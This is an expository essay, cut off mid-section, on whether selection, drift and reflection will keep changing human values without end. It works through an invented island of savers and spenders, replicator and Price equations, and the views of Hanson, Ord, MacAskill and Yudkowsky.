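# Whether Competition and Cultural Evolution Will Keep Changing Values Without End

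## What it means for values to change by selection, drift or reflection

People's values have changed a great deal over history, and writers on the long-term future disagree about what will change them next. The economist Robin Hanson expects competition and cultural evolution to cause most of the change and reasoning to add little. The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill hope that humanity can give reasoning a much larger role than it has had so far. In *Evolved Preferences*, a short online message, Hanson (1997) pointed out that if people like those now living dominated a rich future civilisation, they would probably approve of its choices, because it would share their values. He then asked whether evolutionary pressure would leave their descendants wanting the same things.

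Several authors propose that humanity should aim for whatever people would want after learning more and thinking for a very long time. The dispute matters for this proposal because, if competition changes values faster than reflection does, there may be no one left who wants to pursue that aim.

### One island, four explanations

On an imaginary island of 1,000 farming households, 900 are spenders, who believe a harvest is for the people who grew it. The other 100 are savers, who believe a great-grandchild's hunger matters as much as their own and store a large part of every harvest. Ten generations later, nearly nine in ten households are savers.

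The two groups differ in their values, meaning what an agent or a society ultimately cares about, as distinct from its beliefs about how to get it. Values and beliefs are easy to confuse. If the spenders had merely learned that droughts come every seven years rather than every thirty, they would store more grain to feed themselves. Their barns would look like the savers', but they would care no more about their great-grandchildren than before.

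The savers' values might have won because somebody argued for them. A spender already goes without food to feed a hungry child, and it is hard to say why it should matter when the child is born. Ord made an argument of this kind in *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about his book of the same name. If people matter 1% less for every year later that they live, then an older brother matters more than his younger brother, even if their lives are equally long and contain the same kinds of experience. Ord thinks most people find that crazy. Islanders who change their minds for such reasons are changing their values by reflection, which means revising them through argument, evidence, imagination and the search for consistency.

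Values can also spread without argument. Suppose a drought comes, the families who saved grain have full barns, and their neighbours start saving too. The neighbours are at first only copying a habit, but their children may come to value saving. In *How Social Norms Are Like Chili Peppers*, Turchin explains how this can happen. Children who grow up where people prize hot food learn to enjoy the burn of a chili. Similarly, people who grow up under a norm come to feel good about keeping it and sick at the thought of breaking it. This is how grandchildren can come to feel disgust at anyone who eats the seed corn, even if their grandparents stored grain only because it worked.

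The savers may also just have had more surviving children. Let every two saver households leave three in the next generation, because fewer of their children starve, while the spenders exactly replace themselves, and let all children keep their parents' view. After ten generations the hundred saver households have become 100 × 1.5¹⁰, or about 5,770. There are still 900 spender households. The savers' share has gone from 10% to about 86.5% without a single person changing their mind. (The island had better be a large one.)

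The remaining cause is chance. If the elders chose one schoolteacher by lot, and all the island's children learned their attitudes from that teacher, there would be a one in ten chance of picking a saver, and the whole island would then turn to saving within a generation. Biologists use the term random drift for chance changes in how common variants are when no variant is favoured. Drift has large effects only when numbers are small. If each new household instead took its view from a random household of the previous generation, the savers' share would typically wander by only about three percentage points in ten generations. On an island of twenty households it would wander by about nineteen. A big shift across a big population therefore needs some other explanation, unless everyone was learning from the same few people.

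### Selection, fitness and cultural evolution

Selection is change in the make-up of a population because some variants survive, spread or are copied more than others. Copying the successful and outbreeding the neighbours are both selection, though they feel very different to the people living through them. A variant's fitness is the rate at which it leaves copies or descendants, relative to its rivals. In the version with the starving children, the savers' view has 1.5 times the fitness of the spenders' view. Fitness can come from converts as well as births, which is how a celibate religious order can last for centuries.

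One culture can also displace another by means other than growth and imitation. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which Hanson quotes in his review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, lists conquest, immigration, a greater ability to survive in a new environment, and population growth. For example, a saver island could spread saving by conquering its neighbours.

Cultural evolution is the wider term, covering change in socially learned behaviour, norms and values through copying, innovation and unequal success. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2009) counts values among the traits that people acquire by social learning, along with skills, beliefs and artefacts. It adds that a changing mix of traits is not enough to show that a culture evolves, because that depends on the mechanism behind the change. *Cultural Selection* (Lewens 2024) describes one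 candidate mechanism, cultural selection, as a process akin to natural selection that operates as learned items pass from demonstrators to observers.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Cultural Evolution* (2007), Fracchia and Lewontin argued in 1999 that culture has no counterpart to biological reproduction or natural selection, and that forcing it into an evolutionary scheme leaves out power relations and each society's particular history. They have a point about what such models omit. If a chief on the island hanged spenders, a table of growth rates would leave out his use of power.

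But the part of the theory that matters for values is fairly undemanding. Selection requires later holders of a trait to resemble earlier ones, but the resemblance can come from genes or from what parents teach. The copying can also be inaccurate. The same entry describes a 1998 model by Henrich and Boyd in which individuals are bad at working out what others think but have an exaggerated tendency to adopt the most common view. This tendency corrects many of their errors, so the mix of views in one generation ends up close to the mix in the last. In the case of saving, there is enough resemblance if children who grow up among savers are more likely to become savers themselves.

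### When the causes mix

The contrast between selection and reflection is less sharp than the four stories suggest. *Cultural Evolution* describes the spread of a scientific hypothesis as a struggle between memes (Richard Dawkins's word for ideas, tunes and techniques that make copies of themselves as they pass between people). The same events can also be described as scientists accepting the theory that explains more, and both descriptions are accurate. Read literally, the definition of selection includes a view that spreads because people find the case for it convincing, since that view has been "copied more than others". Reflection is then a special case of selection.

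Selection and reflection differ in which feature of a view leads people to adopt it. Suppose the islanders with full barns love to repeat the argument about great-grandchildren, which may be sound but also makes their wealth look like virtue. If they would not have adopted an equally sound argument that condemned full barns, and would have kept an equally flattering one with a flaw in it, then they adopted this one because it flattered them, whatever reasons they would have given. In most real cases, flattery and soundness probably both played a part, and nobody can rerun the history to find out how much each mattered.

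These causes can also act in sequence. One family might reason its way to saving and then have more grandchildren than anyone else, so that a value that began in reflection spreads through births. Or savers might first become a majority through luck or fertility, and their philosophers might find strong arguments for thrift only afterwards.

This matters because a value can be adaptive, helping a lineage or culture to persist and grow over the long run, without being good. In the passages that Hanson quotes, MacAskill says that higher fertility or faster economic growth does not make a society morally superior, and that the most important ways of improving moral views are reason, reflection and empathy. If the savers prevailed by winning the argument, their victory is at least some evidence that they were right. If they prevailed because more of their children survived, it is evidence about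 infant mortality rather than about whether saving is right. The tenth generation of islanders cannot tell from their own feelings which of these happened, because saving will seem obviously correct to them however it spread. In an interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Will MacAskill*, MacAskill said that if the Nazis had won the war, people today would be congratulating themselves on their moral progress.

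In the same interview MacAskill denied that moral progress is a random walk. He counts the best arguments among the many forces that act on what people believe, though as "a weak force, unfortunately", and he wants to build a society in which they have more influence. Hanson also doubts that deliberation has done much to change values so far, but he expects its influence to stay weak. In *On Evolved Values* he predicts that descendants who have been through enough selection will simply value having more descendants.

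### Aiming at what people would want on reflection

Extrapolated values are the values people would hold if they knew more, thought longer and reasoned better. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) describes a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside, when it is actually in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instruction without helping him, and in a clear enough sense he wants box B. In a harder case, Fred wants to kill Steve and believes that he is protecting others, when in fact he hates Steve and would be horrified by the plan once the hatred faded. Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how difficult it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. The distance is small in the case of the box, because Fred would agree at once. If the distance were great enough, he would find his own extrapolated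 wishes incomprehensible.

Yudkowsky, an AI researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed that a superintelligent AI should first work out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition and act on it. He defined this as what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes agree and leave options open where they diverge. Yudkowsky wanted the procedure to capture moral growth, so that people could discover now which of their customs will one day seem as wrong as slavery does today. He also wanted it to model how people influence one another, though it might exclude some forms of cultural evolution as not worth extrapolating, such as a search for the most appealing trash-talk TV show.

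In the long reflection that Ord and MacAskill propose, living people would do the thinking. In passages of *The Precipice* reproduced in the blog post *Reading List Preview* (2022), Ord imagines that humanity first makes the risk of its own destruction very low, then takes perhaps "centuries (or more)" before making any major irreversible change. The aim is a final answer to which future is best. That may be the true answer, if moral questions have one, or else the answer on which people would converge under ideal reflection. If they would not converge, Ord would settle for the best conciliation between the remaining views. MacAskill has suggested longer periods. In a 2018 interview quoted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), he pictured ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, which he compared to a few minutes' thought before choosing a career. In Forethought's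 *Viatopia* (2026), he treats the long reflection as one possible form of a broader goal, an intermediate society that is on track for a near-best future. Critics doubt that anyone could keep the world from changing for long enough.

On the island, we could ask what the 900 spender households would want if they knew everything about famine and had a century to think it over. There may be an answer, though possibly a muddled one, and it does not depend on how many children the savers go on having. The spenders might come to favor saving, or they might conclude that feasts matter in a way the savers have never understood.

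One question is whether selection will in fact outweigh reasoning in the long run. Ord said in an interview that humanity could let evolution continue or direct it, and that he hoped people would choose carefully and deliberately. This assumes that someone will be in a position to choose. The spenders never were, because no one put the matter to a vote, and they were already a small minority by the time the change was large enough to notice.

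The other question is about what to aim for, and whether a target defined by reflection loses its point if selection wins. Being outbred would not make the spenders mistaken, though working out what they would have wanted might seem of little use if nobody left on the island cares. A spender who saw this coming might think the target more urgent for that reason. It is also hard to say whose reflection should count. Savers of the tenth generation could think for a century too, but they would start from intuitions shaped by ten generations of selection, and they might reach conclusions that their spender neighbours never would.

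## How selection changes values and whether the change ever ends

The savers took over the island without anyone deciding that they should. A change of this kind requires only three conditions. People must differ in their values. They must get those values from earlier people, at least closely enough to resemble them more than they would by chance. And people with some values must leave more successors than people with others. Darwin set the same conditions for evolution in animals such as finches, and Mesoudi (2011), in a book also called *Cultural Evolution*, examines whether human culture meets them.

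Variation in values is easy to find. By one encyclopedia's estimate, the world has more than 10,000 distinct religions. Values can also compete without anyone fighting. Darwin wrote of a plant at the edge of a desert struggling against drought, and two values compete in the same sense if the people who hold one of them survive hard times in greater numbers. On transmission, Mesoudi cites strong correlations between parents and children in religious belief, and evidence that early immigrants to the United States handed down their attitudes to civic duty for generations. He also reports that the children of recent immigrants become indistinguishable from long-term residents within a generation or two. Both findings suggest that people learn these beliefs and attitudes rather than inherit them genetically, but they give very different impressions of how well parents' values survive.

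### From 1% to a majority

Much of the mathematics that Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, survey starts from the replicator equation:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that holds value i, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast that share changes. The group that holds value i grows at rate fᵢ, and f̄ is the population's average growth rate, weighted by group size. So a share rises when its holders multiply faster than average. Hofbauer and Sigmund write fᵢ as (Ax)ᵢ, where A is a table of how well each type does when it meets each other type, and x is the current mix of types. A group's growth rate can therefore change as the population around it changes. For now, we assume that growth rates are constant.

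Suppose that 1% of a population holds some value and that their number grows by 2% a year, while everyone else's grows by 1%. At the start there is one holder for every 99 others, and each year that ratio rises by a factor of 1.02/1.01. The holders pass half when (1.02/1.01)ᵗ = 99, which gives t = ln 99 / ln(1.02/1.01), or about 466 years. (Compounding continuously instead of once a year brings it down to 460.)

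The holders remain a small minority for most of that time. They are 2.6% of the population after one century, 6.8% after two and 16% after three. Their share rises by a hundredth of a percentage point in the first year and by a quarter of a point a year around the halfway mark, when growth is fastest. Going from half to 99% takes another 466 years.

The losing side need not shrink either. If the population starts at a million, the 10,000 holders and the 990,000 others each number about 102 million after 466 years. The losing side would have grown a hundredfold, and its members might reasonably have concluded that nothing was wrong.

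The time a value takes to spread depends much more on the size of its growth advantage than on how rare it is at the start. If its holders grow by 2% a year and everyone else by 1%, a value held by 1% of people takes 466 years to reach half. A value that begins with one person in a million is ten thousand times rarer but takes only three times as long, about 1,400 years. If the holders grow by 1.1% a year instead of 2%, getting from 1% to half takes about 4,600 years. Even 466 years is a long time to keep a constant lead. A group that reached half in 2026 would have had to stay a percentage point ahead since 1560, through the Industrial Revolution and the fall in birth rates that followed it.

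### What gets lost on the way, and what persuasion adds

The calculation also assumes that holders of the value never give it up and that all their children keep it. Suppose instead that a small fraction of holders switch to the other view each year.

| Holders who leave each year | Holders who leave within 30 years | When the value passes half | Share where it levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 466 years | Nearly 100% |
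| 0.25% | 7% | 682 years | About 75% |
| 0.5% | 14% | Never | 49% |
| 1% | 26% | Never | 0% |

The break-even point is a loss of 0.98% of holders a year, or roughly a quarter every thirty years. A fast-growing sect that loses a quarter of each generation therefore loses its whole growth advantage. If its children assimilate as quickly as the immigrants' children in Mesoudi's account, its birth rate will do almost nothing to spread its values.

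The geneticist George Price found a way to separate unequal growth from changes of view. In the form that Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, use, Price's equation is

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Each person has a number z for how far they hold the value. If savers are given 1 and spenders 0, the average z̄ is the savers' share. Δz̄ is the change in that average from one generation to the next. A person's number of successors is w, and the average number is w̄. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if people with a higher z tend to have more successors, negative if they tend to have fewer, and zero if there is no connection. Δz without the bar is the average difference in z between a person's successors and that person. E is the average over everybody, and multiplying by w gives more weight to people with more successors. Cov(w, z) is the change from selection,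 and E(w Δz) is the change from transmission.

On the island, one household in ten started as savers, and each saver household left 1.5 households while each spender household left one. The average w̄ is 1.05 and the covariance is 0.045. If all children agree with their parents, the transmission term is zero and the savers' share rises by 0.045/1.05, from 10% to 14.3%. If a third of the savers' children become spenders, the transmission term is −0.05, and the savers' share falls even though they still have 1.5 times as many children as spenders.

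Now suppose the savers' children all keep saving, and one in twenty of the spenders' children hears the argument about great-grandchildren and accepts it. The transmission term becomes 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, equal to the selection term. Persuading 5% of the spenders' children does as much for the savers as a 50% lead in surviving children, because spenders outnumber savers nine to one. Arguments have their best chance of mattering while a value is rare. By the time half the island saves, the same rate of persuasion contributes only a fifth as much as selection does.

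Whether persuasion counts as transmission depends on how we define a successor. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle 2020) applies a version of the equation to culture in which a person's successors are all those who learn from them, related or not. If the wealth of savers draws islanders to a saver preacher, the preacher has many successors and the change counts as selection. If a girl learns from her spender uncle but comes to disagree after thinking over what he told her, the change counts as transmission. The kind of reflection that Ord and MacAskill hope for would mostly fall under the transmission term, which also includes forgetting, mishearing and wishful thinking.

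Nettle explains that for genes the transmission term is usually close to zero, because DNA is copied faithfully whatever it encodes. People nearly always alter what they learn, often in the same direction. He simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, each learning from five singers of the previous generation, and tracked how unpredictable their songs were. In one simulation, singers with simpler songs attracted more pupils, so selection made songs simpler. In another, pupils chose teachers at random but forgot some of the surprising notes and replaced them with obvious ones, which also made songs simpler. In a third, virtuosos with difficult songs attracted the most pupils, so selection favoured difficulty, but the pupils' memory errors outweighed it and songs still became simpler, producing a graph almost identical to the other two.

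The same could happen to a demanding moral code if its most devout followers attract the most disciples, but each generation of disciples is a little less strict than the last. A historian who sees a value spread for centuries cannot tell from the trend alone whether selection, good arguments or faulty memory caused it. The equation is also of little use for forecasting, because it is an identity that holds for any change, and filling it in requires already knowing who learned from whom and with what result.

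### Corporations, and copies that are not exact

*No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, a 2007 essay by Yudkowsky, argues that how far selection can build up depends on how faithfully traits are copied. It replies to Perry Metzger, who had compared getting rid of Darwinian evolution to getting rid of gravity and wrote that as long as resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics, "you have selection pressure". Yudkowsky asked how much pressure. Corporations compete, die and occasionally spin off children, but the children do not much resemble their parents, partly because a firm's character depends a lot on its senior people and "CEOs cannot divide themselves by fission". If a firm's great-great-grandchildren have little in common with it, selection can build up over only about four generations, and the effects of any earlier selection are lost.

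Copying DNA introduces roughly one error per hundred million bases in each generation. This low error rate leaves time for a gene with a 3% advantage to spread, which takes 768 generations in Yudkowsky's example, and then for another gene that depends on it to arise. Corporations had been through ten generations at most when he wrote. Bankruptcy removes incompetent firms, but he compared this to the night sky, where long-lived stars are easier to find than short-lived ones but don't make future stars burn longer.

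His list of conditions is therefore stricter than Darwin's. He asks for high-fidelity inheritance over many generations, a lasting correlation between characteristics and reproduction, and frequent births that replace a significant part of the population. But these are conditions for building complex adaptations, which need many parts to come together, and a shift in values can be much simpler. A commenter on the essay gave the example of self-copying nanobots. If one has a fault in the circuit that should stop it copying, its descendants can soon outnumber all the rest after a single step of selection, with no new complexity. Likewise, a tenth of the island's households, the savers, already cared about their great-grandchildren, so selection only changed the proportions.

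Yudkowsky's worry about fidelity still has some force here. At thirty years per generation, the 466-year example needs about fifteen generations of fairly faithful copying. If the copying stopped being faithful after four generations, the holders would have grown from 1% to about 3%. But another commenter observed that firms copy each other's successful ideas without anything like parenthood, so business methods might evolve even if businesses do not. Someone else doubted that such ideas stay the same as they pass from one mind to the next.

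The anthropologists Dan Sperber, Scott Atran and Pascal Boyer have argued that people reconstruct ideas from what others say and do instead of copying them, and do so too inaccurately for selection to have much effect. If learners misread another person's view 20% of the time, in either direction, a view that 80% of people hold will fall to 68% in the next generation, then 61%, then 56%, even if nobody prefers the alternative. But Henrich and Boyd find that if learners follow the apparent majority among ten people, the error for the population as a whole is no more than about 2%.

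Conformity makes it hard for rare values to spread. If 1% of a population are savers, someone who looks at ten random people will almost never see a majority of savers. Conformity therefore protects established values not only from error but also from new values with a modest advantage. Henrich and Boyd accept that, under these conditions, selection has to be about as strong as conformity to produce cumulative change. They think it often is, because people can imitate the successful within years, without waiting for births and deaths. In their example, though, holders of the new view are twice as successful as everyone else. A value such as saving, with a one-percentage-point lead in yearly growth, would not spread in such a population unless its holders lived together, so that their children grew up seeing mostly savers. Selection would then act largely on whole communities, and Hanson came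 to argue that selection at that level has weakened.

The same paper shows that selection can still decide which ideas spread when people are strongly drawn to a few simple ones. Henrich and Boyd cite a finding that farmers and landowners in Illinois overwhelmingly split the crop either half and half or two to one, although the quality of the land varies widely. If everyone's idea of a fair share quickly moves to one of those two splits, the population divides into two camps, and even a slight tendency to imitate one camp can decide which wins. They simulated 200 people, with the pull toward the simple ideas ten times as strong as selection, and the result still followed the replicator equation closely. With fewer people or weaker selection, the less-imitated camp was more likely to win by chance.

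Their last model is about skills such as making arrows. Nobody in it makes an exact copy, and the typical copy is worse than the original, but skill can still rise if everyone imitates the best maker and there are enough learners that a few surpass that maker through lucky mistakes. The model applies less well to values, because a hunter can see whose arrows fly straight, but there is no comparable way to see whose idea of a fair share is best.

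### Patience among investors

The savers' concern for later generations is a kind of patience, and economists have studied in some detail how competition affects patience. An investor who cares more about the future spends less now, so the investor's wealth grows faster. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) studied complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible future event, such as a contract that pays only if it rains in Kansas on a particular day in 2090. They proved that who keeps a share of consumption in the very long run in these markets depends only on how much people discount the future and how accurate their beliefs are. Two investors who match on both can have quite different attitudes to risk, and neither will drive the other out.

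Suppose, for simplicity, that every doubling of consumption is worth the same to an investor and that everyone's beliefs are correct. If patient investors value next year's well-being at 98% of this year's and impatient ones value it at 97%, the ratio of patient to impatient wealth rises by a factor of 0.98/0.97 a year. Patient investors who start with 1% of the wealth then own half of it after about 448 years. Mistaken beliefs can easily outweigh this advantage. If investors bet each year on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, patient investors who think the coin is fair lose about 2% a year relative to investors who know the odds, which is twice what they gain from patience.

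Real markets are incomplete, meaning that people cannot insure against every risk, such as their descendants squandering an inheritance. Blume and Easley show that in incomplete markets their result can fail and other preferences can affect who survives. For example, if farmers cannot insure their harvests, one who fears a lean year more than an equally patient neighbour does, or who wrongly expects a famine, may store more grain. Selection still happens in such an economy, but it may favour fear or error where it would otherwise have favoured patience.

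Even with complete markets, the theorem is about the fortunes of particular investors, and real investors die. Patience can take over a society's wealth only if the heirs are patient too, and a small rate of defection among heirs hinders this as much as it hindered the growing sect.

### Where selection settles

None of this implies that values will keep changing forever. In the 466-year example, 99% of the population holds the value after 933 years, so selection can raise that share by at most one more percentage point. Once everyone has the same value, the covariance between values and successors is zero, and selection no longer changes values.

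When there are only two types, Hofbauer and Sigmund list three possible outcomes, leaving aside the case where both always do equally well. One type may do better whatever the mix, and take over. Each may do better when it is rare, and the population then settles at a stable mixture. For instance, a village that needs somebody to deal with wolves may have room for a few people who love danger, but not for a hundred. Or each type may do better when it is common. A weekly day of rest, for example, is easiest to keep if the neighbours keep the same one. In this case, whichever type starts far enough ahead wins, so two islands with the same climate can settle permanently on different customs. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone follows it, no small minority with another strategy can gain ground. Every such strategy is a stable resting point of the replicator equation.

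Evolution can slow even when new variants keep appearing. Mahadevan and Fisher (2024), in *Continual Evolution in Nonreciprocal Ecological Models*, describe evolution in a fixed environment, where types do not affect each other, as roughly a climb up a landscape whose height is fitness. The climb slows near a peak because fewer mutations increase fitness. That peak need not be the highest, or pleasant for those who end up there.

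Selection can also stop because nothing is being born or dying. In the essay on corporations, Yudkowsky imagined self-copying nanodevices that eat the whole Earth. They would have nothing left to make copies from, and less than one further generation might pass before the Sun died. Selection also needs heritable variation, and he discussed a proposal from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, to prevent it by encrypting such devices' instructions so that any copying error would scramble them completely. An AI that preserved its goals as exactly might end selection on values in the same way if it had no rivals.

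### What could keep values changing

The simplest way to keep selection going is to keep changing the conditions. Turchin explains that spicy cooking spread in hot countries, where food spoils quickly, because chilies kill microbes. It did not spread in cold countries, where it brought no such benefit. Refrigeration removes that benefit in hot countries too, because it keeps meat from spoiling quickly. Mahadevan and Fisher note that evolution can continue indefinitely without slowing if the environment never stops changing. For values, this requires an unending supply of new technologies or other changes. These changes also have to affect which values spread, by altering who has children or whom people imitate.

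Even if nothing else changes, rival populations can force each other to keep adapting, because each one's progress changes what the other needs to succeed. The biologist Leigh Van Valen named this effect in 1973 after Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, who has to run to stay in the same place. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) notes that such rivals can get stuck in cycles where no improvement lasts. For example, one religion might keep getting better at winning converts while a neighbouring one keeps getting better at keeping its members' children in the faith, for as long as both exist.

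Mahadevan and Fisher asked whether such turnover can continue forever among competitors that are not predators or parasites of one another. In their models, many strains of microbe live on a common set of resources. A new strain arrives, some of the old ones may die out for good, and the community settles before the next arrival. If strains interact through resources and affect one another even slightly unequally, the rate at which new strains succeed does not decline. This holds even when some strains are better at everything, as long as very large advantages are rare enough. Richard Lenski's long-running experiment with *E. coli* gives the pattern some support, because gains in fitness over the ancestral strain slowed but successful mutations kept coming as often as before.

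But the outcome depends on how the strains interact. In another family of models, where strains affect one another directly and only slightly unequally, evolution kept slowing down and a handful of strains eventually made up a substantial part of the community. Mahadevan and Fisher call this the oligarch phase. Nobody has established which of these patterns human values would follow, but a world in which a few huge cultures seldom lose ground might resemble the oligarch phase. The models also depend on the addition of new strains, which for values means that people would have to keep inventing new things to care about.

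Cycles can occur without new inventions. Suppose that the island has peaceable farmers, raiders, and avengers who keep weapons and punish every raid. Raiders prosper among the peaceable and avengers prosper among raiders, but when raiders are scarce the peaceable do better than the avengers because they spend no time training. Hofbauer and Sigmund show that the course of this rock-paper-scissors game depends on each type's gain against the type it beats and its loss against the type that beats it, both compared with meeting its own kind. If the product of the three gains exceeds the product of the three losses, the swings die down to a fixed mixture. If the products are equal, the shares repeat the same cycle forever. If the product of the losses is greater, the swings get wider, until almost everyone is a raider, then an avenger, then peaceable, and so on. No type ever quite vanishes in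 the equation, but on a real island the avengers would sooner or later die out, and the raiders would then take over permanently.

*Diversity in Evolutionary Dynamics* (2024) finds that diversity among species that evolve against each other never stops rising and falling if there is no pure Nash equilibrium, meaning no choice of one type for each species at which none would do better by switching. If such an equilibrium does exist, the population may settle there. The statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that natural selection always raises average fitness does not apply when rivals evolve together. Average fitness can fall along the way, so endless selection would not have to make anyone better even at surviving.

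With four types, simulations of the replicator equation can be chaotic, so that tiny differences at the start grow until the outcomes have little in common. Ispolatov and Doebeli (2013), in *Chaos and Unpredictability in Evolution*, looked for chaos in the evolution of traits themselves. They modelled a single species in a constant environment, with selection acting on many traits at once:

dyᵢ/dt = Σⱼ bᵢⱼ yⱼ + Σⱼₖ aᵢⱼₖ yⱼ yₖ − yᵢ³

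Here yᵢ is the population's level of trait i, bᵢⱼ is the effect of trait j on the direction in which trait i evolves, and aᵢⱼₖ is the joint effect of traits j and k on that direction. The sums run over all the traits. The cubed term pulls extreme levels back. If each trait affects only its own evolution, the population always settles down. To see what happens when traits affect each other's evolution, Ispolatov and Doebeli drew 50 random sets of coefficients for each number of traits. Chaos began to appear in a significant fraction of cases at about 15 traits, became the dominant outcome at about 35, and was practically the only outcome above 75.

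Human values may well have that many interacting parts, but nobody has measured how they interact, so the random coefficients are a substitute for measurements. Ispolatov and Doebeli say that direct data are scarce even for ordinary organisms. In their model, chaotic change stays within a limited region, and a population with many traits eventually passes near almost every combination that the region allows. Values that changed in this way would never settle, but they would not keep moving further from today's values, and something close to today's mixture would eventually return.

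Values could still change through random drift. If savers and spenders did equally well and new households copied old ones at random, a view that started with a tenth of the island's 1,000 households would have a one in ten chance of eventually becoming universal. It would take about 650 generations on average for every household to hold the same view. After that, drift could not change values either, unless someone came up with a new value that spread just as well as the old one.

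Metzger's comparison with gravity is therefore incomplete. Limited resources and heritable differences can start selection, but values will keep changing forever only if conditions never stop changing, rivals never stop adapting to one another, values interact in a way that produces lasting cycles or chaos, or chance can always replace values with equally successful ones. It is safe to assume that conditions will keep changing for the next few centuries, but much less safe to assume it for the next billion years, since there may eventually be nothing important left to invent. The Red Queen race between rivals can continue only if none of them ever wins outright.

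## Hanson's argument that selection will decide the values of the distant future

Hanson expects selection on values to settle down eventually, once our descendants simply value having more descendants. He reaches this conclusion in a few short steps in his 2021 post *On Evolved Values*, and calls it one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows.

Hanson begins with behaviour. Evolution roughly favours creatures that do whatever leaves them more descendants in the long run, regardless of what goes on in their heads. If a creature has a brain, we can often describe its actions using expected utility theory, in which an agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the action with the highest total. Described this way, a creature shaped by a long history of selection acts roughly as if it had accurate beliefs and wanted many descendants relative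 to its rivals. For example, a blackbird that spends all day feeding its chicks behaves much as if it cared about its lineage, without having any thoughts about it. Hanson claims this only for the kinds of environment in which the selection took place.

People can think about their values far more abstractly than a blackbird can, yet Hanson says they still have "a big mess of opaque habits and desires". A liking for sweetness, for example, once led people to ripe fruit and now also leads them to diet drinks. He thinks a mind in varied and changing surroundings would do better to hold the goal itself in a simple, abstract form and work out the means each time. Suppose traders start bringing cheap grain to the island every summer. Savers who feel sick at the thought of an empty barn will keep filling theirs, but a family that only ever stored grain in order to have more descendants, and knows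 it, will sell the barn and raise another child. If conditions keep changing, such families will gain a little with every change, until nearly everyone descends from them and thinks as they do.

Humans are a difficult case for this argument, because they have very general minds and do not pursue fitness. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* describes their values as much more complex and fragile than inclusive genetic fitness, which counts the genes an organism passes on both directly and through its relatives. Hanson would agree about people today, but his prediction concerns what happens after much more selection. The complexity of human values even supports his argument slightly, because selection needs faithful copying, and a goal that fits in one sentence should be easier to copy faithfully than a complex set of desires.

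But wanting descendants is only one of the things that produce them. One group might score 10 out of 10 for wanting descendants but only 2 for competence at getting what it wants, while another scores 4 for wanting them and 8 for competence. If the number of surviving children depends on the product of the two scores, the second group wins by 32 to 20, and the average desire for descendants falls. Selection might strengthen that desire later, when everyone left is competent. That could take a very long time, and Hanson says only that the selection must be "sufficient".

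Many different goals can also produce the same behaviour. *Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe* raises the worry that a second run of evolution under similar pressures could produce creatures with quite different values but similar fitness. Someone who wants the galaxy full of music a million years from now needs descendants to play it. While competition is fierce, she may save, expand and raise children just as someone who wants descendants for their own sake would. Selection acts on behaviour, so it cannot favour one over the other unless they behave differently. The music lover might, for example, sometimes give in and hold a concert too early. Hanson needs some such difference to show that selection will produce creatures that know they value descendants, rather than creatures that only act as if they do. His argument is strong for minds that run on habit,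 but weaker for minds that can easily work out that a future full of music requires descendants.

### Governments, groups and the colour purple

Hanson expects this prediction to hold in any society that allows enough selection. If descendants live among mobs that punish anyone who breaks their norms, he expects selection for pleasing the mob. If a democratic world government decides who may reproduce and how, he expects selection for gaining influence over that government, and under an autocrat, for gaining the autocrat's favour. Each of these would be a way to have more descendants. The argument does not depend on biology, so he applies it to artificial descendants as well. He also applies it to whole communities or work teams that reproduce as single units, which he thinks would come to value the reproduction of both the unit and its members.

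A government might still matter more than this suggests. If it allowed only people who had shown real concern for strangers to have children, and its test was very hard to fake, being kind might be the easiest way to pass. In a note added to the post, Hanson concedes that many equilibria may be possible, including some in which maximising reproduction also serves other values that people want. He doubts that anyone could maintain the right conditions for long, and thinks the equilibrium might drift. The only real way out he sees is to stop evolution through a strong government over all of civilisation, and he thinks its drawbacks are too great to accept.

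Hanson thinks many people misunderstand cultural selection and believe they are winning if anything they promote is growing. In his example, someone may be making the world more purple and still be losing, if the habits, beliefs and genes that led them to promote purple are reproducing less than their rivals.

An invented example shows how the visible signs of a value can spread while the group that holds it shrinks. A sect of 1,000 purple-lovers paints one house per member every year, and the paint lasts fifty years. The sect shrinks by 2% a year because its members spend money on paint that their neighbours spend on raising children. The number of purple houses still rises for fifty years, to about 32,000. In year 49, a member who saw more purple houses every year could conclude that the love of purple was spreading, though the sect would already have lost more than 60% of its people. After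 year fifty, the number of purple houses also falls by 2% a year.

Hanson says the same about altruism. If you build a useful bridge at the expense of the traits that led you to build it, there will be fewer bridge-builders later, and he asks whether civilisation is better off with more such acts now and fewer in the future. But people who admire the bridge may imitate its builder, and converts count towards fitness as much as children do. If the sect's neighbours take up purple because they like how it looks, purple no longer depends on the sect. The purple example does show that the growth of one trait is poor evidence of success. Whether the builder or the sect is losing depends on what we count as theirs.

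### More of what?

"More descendants" is also less definite than it sounds. Suppose some island households gamble on a risky crop, and their numbers triple in a good generation and shrink to a quarter in a bad one. Their careful neighbours grow by 10% in both. If good and bad generations are equally likely, the gamblers' average growth factor is 1.625, against 1.1 for the careful households.

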